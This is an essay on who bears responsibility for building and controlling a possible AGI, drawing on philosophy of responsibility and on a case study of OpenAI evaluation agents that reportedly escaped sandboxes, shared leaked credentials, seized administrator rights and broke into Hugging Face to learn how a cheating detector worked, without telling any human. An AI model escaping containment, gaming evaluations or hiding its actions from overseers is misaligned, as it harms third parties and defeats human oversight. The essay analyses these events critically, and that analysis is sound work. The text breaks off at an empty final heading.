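# Responsibility for Building and Controlling a Possible AGI, and What Readiness Would Require

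## What is being built, by whom, and what "responsible" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper about machines that could rival the human brain, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for the title of a book. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek were all trying to build AGI, according to *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers by an opponent of the attempt. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra.

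Who is responsible for building and controlling a possible AGI depends partly on facts about companies and laws, and partly on what "AGI" and "responsible" mean. People currently use "AGI" in several ways, and "responsible" has at least four meanings.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system has to be good at many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing each step. The definition is hard to apply to a model in a laboratory because nobody can observe what share of paid work a system does better than people until it has been tried on a great deal of that work.

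*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental ability rather than economic effects. An AGI must equal or surpass a well-educated adult both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system with perfect marks in the other nine and no such memory would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system well short of 100% could still displace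 a lot of workers.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a profile of ten faculties instead of a single score. The faculties include reasoning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then see where the system falls in the human range. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it, though even then Burnell and colleagues would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions. DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme, from 2023, compared systems with skilled adults instead. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent" meant the 50th percentile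 of that group across most tasks, and "Expert" the 90th. Matching half of adults with at least a secondary education is easier than matching half of the people who are good at a task, so even within one company the standard depends on the comparison group.

The same machine can count as AGI under some of these definitions and not others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and there was too little evidence about labour to judge it under the economic family. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so this is one person's demonstration. Still, the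 public argument over Astra has gone much the same way.

Astra's most disputed result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its own reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in the standard setup, which does not. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that declaring AGI's arrival before defining it only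 confuses the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

For some years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces a clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest backer, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI existed. A 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to earn early investors their maximum return, about $100 billion. The test changed in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments to it would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring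 AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from The New Stack in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also sets when its arrival can be announced, and that the timing can affect valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A duty that begins "once AGI exists" is therefore weak, because it begins only when somebody with a stake in the answer agrees that AGI exists.

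### Deciding before anyone knows

The order of events makes this worse. A developer settles the design, the data and the computing budget. The training run, the computation by which a model acquires its abilities, then takes weeks or months. Nobody can test those abilities until the run is over, so executives commit the money and the chips before knowing what the system will be able to do.

Testing does not fully close the gap either. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its tools, and accept the awkward result that the intelligence testers attribute to a model depends on the software around it. Astra's two scores, from runs of the same model, show how large this effect can be. A developer could test a model honestly and find it below some threshold, and a customer could then raise it above that threshold with better tools.

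OpenAI's leaders also acknowledge limits to their own foresight. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects the emergent behaviours of AI to become "increasingly difficult to predict". He also recalls that OpenAI hesitated to release its early model GPT-2 over worries he now thinks were misplaced. Brockman goes furthest in his comment about Astra, which puts the recognition of AGI a couple of years after its creation.

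People therefore have to make decisions about a system when they know only that it might become AGI. They are still responsible for the risk they take, whether or not the bad outcome occurs. The essay in AI Frontiers adds an argument based on intent, which is that anyone who doubts that AGI is near can still ask whether companies should be trying so hard to build it. That argument seems right, though limited. A company that names AGI as its mission cannot claim to be surprised that it came close, although the specifics of what the system does may still surprise it.

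In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 mostly academic respondents thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, according to The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*. The survey predates Astra and everything else released in 2026, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. Even if those respondents are right, a low probability of a very large harm reduces the care that builders owe but does not eliminate it.

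### Who decides what

No single person decides to build an AGI. The decision comes in pieces, and different people hold the pieces. Roughly in order:

1. Researchers and engineers choose the model's design, its training data and the behaviour that training rewards. They also run the first tests, so they are often the first to see something odd.
2. Executives decide whether to start a training run, how large to make it, and whether to release the result and to whom. With Astra, OpenAI kept the most dangerous cyber capabilities for a small group of vetted users.
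3. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest commitments.
4. Investors decide whether the money is there and what they want in return for it.
5. Chip and cloud suppliers decide who gets computing capacity, how much, and on what conditions.
6. Outside evaluators decide what to test and what to publish about it. They do not normally decide whether a model ships. The ARC Prize Foundation could publish an unflattering second score for Astra, and that was the extent of its power.
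7. Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, decide which tasks and tools to give it and how closely a person watches. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, had tried Astra on legal work before the launch.
8. Regulators and legislators decide what everyone above them on this list must do, may do and may not do. Legislators write the rules and regulators apply them.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Microsoft is OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. It also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and has a license to OpenAI's models until 2032.

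Executives, investors and suppliers have the most power over a model, but they make their largest choices before training, when the least is known about it. Evaluators and deployers know far more, but only once the model exists. With so many contributors, it is also hard to say how responsible each one is for the outcome, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

Governments belong on the list even when they do nothing, because leaving a technology unregulated is also a choice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI hides this choice, makes the technology seem to advance on its own, and gives governments an excuse not to act. One can accept that argument without sharing the institute's doubts about whether AGI is coming. Listing who decides what is a reasonable way to counter the idea that nobody is deciding.

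### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a ship's captain to distinguish different senses of "responsible". The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety, but he drinks throughout the voyage and loses the ship. He says the storm was responsible for the loss. Doctors find him sane and therefore responsible for his actions, and courts hold him responsible for the deaths.

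Hart distinguished four kinds of responsibility in this story. The captain's duty to his passengers is *role responsibility*, which comes with his post and exists before anything goes wrong. The storm can have only *causal responsibility*, meaning that it helped cause the loss, which does not imply fault. The courts impose *liability responsibility*, which is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Hart also recognised a moral version, exposure to blame. The doctors are reporting on *capacity responsibility*, the ability to understand what law or morality requires, reason about it and act accordingly.

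Suppose an AI agent, a model with tools and a goal, breaks into an outside company's computers during a test. Live Science mentions a series of such incidents. The agent's steps caused the break-in, in the sense that the storm caused the wreck. The engineers who set up the test and the executives who approved it had a duty to contain it as part of their jobs. The computer scientist Alan Kay holds software engineers to this kind of role responsibility. The Irish Times reported that he told a conference they owe a duty of care, just as bridge builders and aeroplane designers do. Whether anyone is liable depends on what the law requires, which is usually some proof of carelessness. The people involved have the capacity for responsibility, but few would confidently ascribe it to the agent. If the agent did something that none of those people could have foreseen, it may seem that no one can be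 blamed, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Much confusion comes from switching between these senses of "responsible". A company, for example, can accept role responsibility in its mission statement and deny liability in court without contradicting itself.

Hart's senses of responsibility also differ in whether they are backward-looking or forward-looking. Blame is backward-looking and requires a harm, or at least a wrong, with some link to the person blamed. A duty to bring something about or prevent it is forward-looking, and it can fall on people who did nothing to create the danger, such as a legislator with the power to pass a law. Altman accepts a duty of this sort when he writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm. Most responsibility for a system that may not exist yet has to be forward-looking, as does any claim that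 society is or is not ready for it. Neglecting a forward-looking duty today is often grounds for blame later.

### Accountability

Having a duty is different from being accountable for it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which is a specific body such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a supervisor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. These can be informal and need not follow every time, but they must be possible.

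Bovens says that openness alone does not meet this definition, because an organisation can publish its records without any particular body having to examine them.

Taken on their own, OpenAI's statements of principle show an actor disclosing a lot without a forum that can hold it to account. In the charter, the company declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. In the 2026 principles, Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. But humanity cannot summon anyone to a hearing, and neither text names a body that could ask whether a rival has come close enough to trigger the promise, rule that it has, or act if OpenAI keeps competing anyway. The 2026 principles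 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, as Euronews (2026) observed, and omit the sentence about a fiduciary duty. Anyone can read both texts and see the difference, but neither gives anyone the right to demand a justification for it. Courts and public authorities may have such a right under other rules, but it would come from those rules and not from OpenAI's decision to publish its principles.

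The expert panel of October 2025 came closer to being a forum. It would have been a specific body with the power to reject a declaration by OpenAI, and commercial rights depended on its verdict. Its announced remit was to judge whether AGI had arrived, not whether OpenAI had behaved well in building it. The two companies that set up the arrangement appear to have ended it by mutual agreement six months later.

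## Control and foresight as conditions of responsibility

A company can owe the public an explanation for an event without deserving blame for it. On most accounts of moral responsibility, a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had control over what happened (the control condition) and foresaw it or should have foreseen it (the foresight condition, which philosophers usually call the epistemic condition). Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

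Each condition gives an AI developer a possible excuse, either that the system acted on its own or that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Both excuses faced a serious test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the two conditions require

A person can have control over what happens without choosing every detail. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has enough control to be responsible for an action when the process behind it is her own and responds to reasons. Suppose a driver turns left at a fork, unaware that a landslide has closed the road on the right. She could not have gone the other way, but she steered the car herself and would have braked for a child. For her to be responsible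 for a consequence, it must also depend on what she does. A manager who can stop a test therefore has some control over its results, even if she chooses none of the steps that an AI agent takes.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962) distinguishes two failures of foresight. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, like a driver who sees the brake warning light and drives on anyway. A negligent person is not aware of the risk but should be, like a driver who has not thought about the brakes for ten years.

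Some philosophers doubt that negligence deserves moral blame. Gideon Rosen argued in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that ignorance excuses a person unless it is her own fault, and that it is her fault only if it stems from an earlier wrong she committed knowingly. On that view, a company that never thought of a danger is blameless unless somebody in it had knowingly skipped a check. George Sher disagreed in *Who Knew?* (2009), arguing that a person can be to blame for missing something she should have recognized from the evidence she had, if the lapse comes from her own habits and attitudes. Sher's view seems the better fit for anyone who has taken on a dangerous job, because looking for the danger is a large part of that job.

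A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have had no real control over the car at that moment. He is still to blame, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. They trace responsibility back to an earlier choice that the person did control, provided he could have foreseen at that point where it might lead.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have been able to foresee to be responsible for a harm. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagined a man who set out as a teenager to become a jerk because it seemed to impress people, and who years later fires his staff with needless cruelty. The boy could hardly have foreseen those firings. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that it is enough that he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Hardly any AI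 developer will foresee the exact route by which a system does harm, so developers would almost never be responsible if that were required, though they often will be if foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough.

The control condition also has a version made for machines. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on Fischer and Ravizza. They set two requirements:

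- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do, and also appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

A well-understood system can meet both requirements with nobody watching it, and both may still go unmet when an operator simply approves every recommendation on the screen.

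### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly released. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release.

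On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The table lists what the agents did alongside what people knew or decided at the time. All dates are in 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, one agent left a note on an internal software service asking other agents for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board. | OpenAI reports no reaction from staff. |
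| 26 May | Agents used the service to reach the open internet. | Around this time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and saw forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gave themselves administrator rights over the service. | A security tool raised an alert. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
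| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. | On 5 July OpenAI found the break-in and took the service offline. It rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. |
| 8–10 July | Agents got online again, started a new board and shared leaked Hugging Face passwords and keys. | OpenAI did not notice. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. |
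| 16–17 July | Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. |
| 19–21 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the link on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, but did not know whose agents were responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four of its private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks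 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The best evidence on what the agents were doing is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

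METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI set the scope, could remove non-public details, and supplied the models that did much of the reading. METR warns that those models made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the scope, so nearly everything public about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI. In a footnote, METR adds that several OpenAI researchers told it these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR does not say there when the researchers learned this.

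### Who had control, and who could foresee it

The people who set up the tests exercised a great deal of control before the agents started. They switched off the filters that stop OpenAI's customers from doing dangerous cyber work, because the filters would have hidden how capable the models were. That was a good reason to remove the filters, but it didn't justify letting all the agents share a service that had its own route to the internet. OpenAI says that the agents needed to install software, and that the arrangement balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

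These people probably could not have foreseen the route, since the agents used previously unknown flaws, but an attempt to cheat was much easier to foresee. OpenAI wrote a decade ago about "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward by a means that nobody intended. There was also a clue in its own records, which showed that the 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved before the attack. An agent trained not to give up will look for another way to pass a task it cannot do, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

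The researchers who trained the main model also had control, because they decided what to reward. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI found this pattern only when it reviewed the records after the attack. The researchers seem negligent at most, and even that depends on whether someone should have read the records sooner.

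The on-call staff of 27 June are in a harder position. They knew that agents were passing messages and moving through the internal network, and they could have recommended a halt. If they realised that the agents might get out and harm somebody, their advice was reckless. But a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they may have thought that what they saw was normal. The technical report does not give their reasons, but it promises clear triggers for escalation and clearer rules about who may pause a run, which suggests that the staff had little guidance in June. If so, more of the fault lies with whoever should have written those rules.

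On 5 July the incident leaders knew of a confirmed administrator-level break-in by agents, so they knew more about the danger than anyone had in May. They repaired the known weaknesses and let the tests start again within two days. OpenAI defends the leaders by saying that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them. That is an odd defence for the company as a whole, because by its own account one team had seen the board in late May and the responders of 27 June had connected it to the same test. Different people in the company each had part of the knowledge, but it did not reach those making the decision.

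Corporate law has long faced the question of whether an organisation knows something when the knowledge is scattered among its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court accepted that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this idea, with some reason, since it can convict an organisation on the basis of knowledge that no single person in it had. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision gives a less strained answer. Executives decide how warnings get from a research team to the people who can stop a test. If they run tests on highly capable agents without a reliable channel for warnings, they can foresee that somebody will one day make a decision without a fact that a colleague already has. They need not foresee an attack on Hugging Face to be responsible for it, just as a drunk driver need not foresee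 which cyclist he will hit.

Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing between 8 and 13 July, so nobody there controlled them in any useful sense. Most of the agents on the board stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI therefore cannot identify any decision of its own that ended the attack, and its responsibility has to rest on the earlier choices.

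OpenAI could have had more control. It already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning as they worked, but mainly on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs. The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI tuned the new monitors with hindsight and nobody outside has checked the claim, so the exact lead time should be treated with some caution. Still, the claim counts against the excuse that the attack was uncontrollable, because the company had a suitable kind of tool and had not used it where the most dangerous tests were running.

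On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the tests failed both requirements for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. The agents were instructed to use one particular weakness in one particular program. METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Their behaviour did not track their designers' reasons, apart from a few small acts of restraint, such as one agent vetoing another's plan to email a researcher to ask for data access. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. The tests failed the tracing requirement because the people who had seen what the agents could do were apparently not the ones who decided to carry on. OpenAI chose to run the tests in that condition,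 so the lack of meaningful control is part of what it did wrong and does not excuse it.

The agents' remarks do not shift the blame from people to the agents, even if they read like a confession. Whether a model that writes such a sentence understands it as a person would is an open question, but human responsibility does not depend on the answer. Likewise, an employer who sends out a worker known to ignore limits remains responsible for sending him.

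### The company's explanation

OpenAI is fairly candid about the causes of the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The technical report attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The report also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

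No human directed the attack, which rules out intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though recklessness and negligence do not require it. The combination of circumstances may have been rare, but OpenAI had chosen the test, the persistence training and the size of the run. The agents added only the message board, and people at OpenAI had seen it twice before the attack.

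The appeal to hindsight has more merit. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. An investigator who picks four or five warnings out of months of logs makes them look much more obvious than they were at the time. Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", which could be unfair to anyone who saw one sign out of context. The restart on 7 July is hardest to excuse, because OpenAI had just taken a service offline after finding that agents controlled it.

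How promptly OpenAI disclosed depends on when one starts counting. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, which is quick, but its staff had first seen forbidden internet access eight weeks earlier. On 26 May, in an unrelated research run, agents had also used the leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to create files on its site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but a warning about it could have given Hugging Face six weeks to prepare. The technical report does not establish that anyone at OpenAI noticed in time to give one.

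The fuller story of the warning signs came out on 26 August. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had changed parts of its public account before then, for instance by adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He does not count dated corrections as a failure of disclosure. That seems right, because a company that had to get every detail correct before speaking would say nothing for weeks. By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had paused some of its model work, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

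### Similar incidents at other companies

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The Decoder, citing METR, adds that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. OpenAI's models are therefore not the only ones that break out of tests. But developers can learn from each other's accidents only if they are published in time, and the statements from Anthropic and Meta came too late to help OpenAI.

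There were public warnings anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It found that on hard tasks agents often broke the limits set for them and acted deceptively. This is broadly what happened in July, though on a far smaller scale. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, not just OpenAI's.

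In July, OpenAI could say with some justice that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack before, but no developer can say so now. After these disclosures, a company that tests capable agents on difficult tasks behind weak barriers knows the risk, so running such a test begins to look reckless, where it might once have been only negligent. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. A shared log would help prevent the next attack and make it much harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they couldn't have known.

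## The argument that learning systems leave nobody responsible

The Hugging Face attack left a trail of human decisions to examine, from the training that rewarded persistence to the restart on 7 July. An older argument in philosophy holds that such a trail can run out. If a machine works out its own behaviour by learning, its makers may neither control nor foresee what it does, and then nobody is responsible for the harm. Companies that face calls for stricter liability now rely on part of this argument. They warn that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign, as McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*

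### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), writing about what he called learning automata. It has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, and control requires knowing enough about the machine to predict how it will behave.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour.
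3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias argued mainly for the claim about prediction. In a conventional program, a person writes each rule, and an investigator can trace a bad result to the line that caused it. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts and nobody chooses individually. Some machines also keep learning in use, so their behaviour depends more on their surroundings and less on their makers. One of Matthias's examples is a lift controller that learns from the traffic in its building. If it strands a visitor on a high floor because of a pattern it learned the week before, neither the programmers, who wrote a sound learning method, nor the building's manager, who used it as instructed, seems to have done anything wrong.

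Matthias largely assumed that the machine is not to blame. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007), an article on autonomous weapons, that holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Matthias concluded that society could either stop using learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

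Recent writers have extended the argument to AI agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that agents behave partly at random, change and adapt, so nobody can separate the human contributions from the machine's. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center imagines a person giving a task to an agent that divides it among thousands of subagents. By the end, he says, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

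### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021) that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. All of them can arise at a frontier developer.

Matthias had in mind the *culpability gap*, in which a harm seems to call for blame or punishment but nobody qualifies for it. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that prosecutors could win a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack, because they would have to show at least recklessness, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Somebody may still deserve moral blame for carelessness, so the gap may be wider in criminal law than in ethics.

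A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people who make or use a system cannot explain its conduct to those it affects. An OpenAI engineer, for example, could hardly have told Hugging Face's staff from her own knowledge why the agents chose the company's servers, since even METR's investigators relied on models for much of the reading.

In a *public accountability gap*, citizens and public bodies cannot get an explanation from those who owe them one. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what the law requires companies to report.

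An *active responsibility gap* exists when people who build or use AI are not sufficiently aware, able or motivated to meet their forward-looking duties. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026). Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Hubinger is aware of the danger and seems motivated to prevent it, but by his own account his company does not yet know how.

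Matthias's argument supports only the culpability gap. OpenAI could have reported the RubyGems incident no matter how unpredictable its models are. A company can also pay for better tools to read its agents' records, or hold back a system it does not know how to make safe.

### Objections to each step

Responsibility rarely requires anyone to predict a particular event. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool it used in handling claims for care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision, with the tool only as a guide. If the plaintiffs are right, it hardly matters that nobody could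 predict which patients the tool would be wrong about, because the company knew how often it made mistakes.

Since July, developers have also had warning that agents can break out of tests, and Calo thinks later defendants could not claim that such an incident was unprecedented. He says that proving it was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Matthias's argument then applies only to harms of a kind that nobody had reason to consider. A system more capable than any before it may well cause such harms, so his argument could be stronger for a future AGI than it was for lifts.

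Unlike Matthias's automata, most of today's language models have internal numbers that stay fixed between versions, so a developer can test the same model that its customers will use. Agents bring back part of the problem because they keep notes and act on them later, but a developer can at least inspect the notes.

Even a developer that could not control a system's behaviour would still control the decision to build it. Salon compares this decision to finding a stopped cable car at the top of a steep hill, with nobody able to see where the tracks lead. Anyone who releases the brakes is responsible for doing so, and not knowing what lies at the bottom is a reason to leave them on. The comparison is partly unfair, since a developer can learn something about a system's behaviour by testing it and expects practical benefits from building it. Salon also suggests that companies' warnings of catastrophe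 may be partly a way to attract investors. Even if that is true, a company that has publicly warned of a danger can't later claim that it never considered it.

However, the decision to build a system does not by itself settle who is to blame for harm the system causes. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, but nobody blames them for every death. If a developer had good reason to build a system, took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky, there may be nobody to blame.

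Someone can still have a duty. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite even if she did nothing wrong. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have based a scheme for classifying AI systems on medieval English law about animals. They sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation answers for them. Low-risk systems with an owner are "Pomeranians". One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall wrote that advice, but the city has to correct it and compensate anyone it harmed. "Pit bulls", such as a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first, also have an owner but need closer regulation. The scheme is less useful for "foxes", such as an open model that thousands of people have copied and modified,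 because they have no owner to pay.

Other writers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that designers are morally entangled with what their systems do and should answer for it much as parents answer for their children. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* derives responsibilities from any control or influence over the events leading up to a harm, including merely making those events possible. This standard is much easier to meet than the control Matthias required, and it suits duties to repair or compensate better than it suits blame.

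The claim that nobody can sensibly blame the machine holds up best. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a 2019 review, notes that the usual legal view rules out criminal responsibility for robots because they lack intentions and other psychological elements of a crime. A more recent paper in Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B proposes six components of "responsible autonomy", including acting on one's own motives and recognising decisions as one's own. The researchers found that the systems in two AI safety incidents from 2026 lacked at least three of the six. RBC-Ukraine's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* reports that people outside the systems had set the systems' goals and rules and could change or cancel them. This supports Matthias's third step but undermines his second, because whoever sets a system's goals and can cancel them has some control over it.

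### Hilbert's five layers

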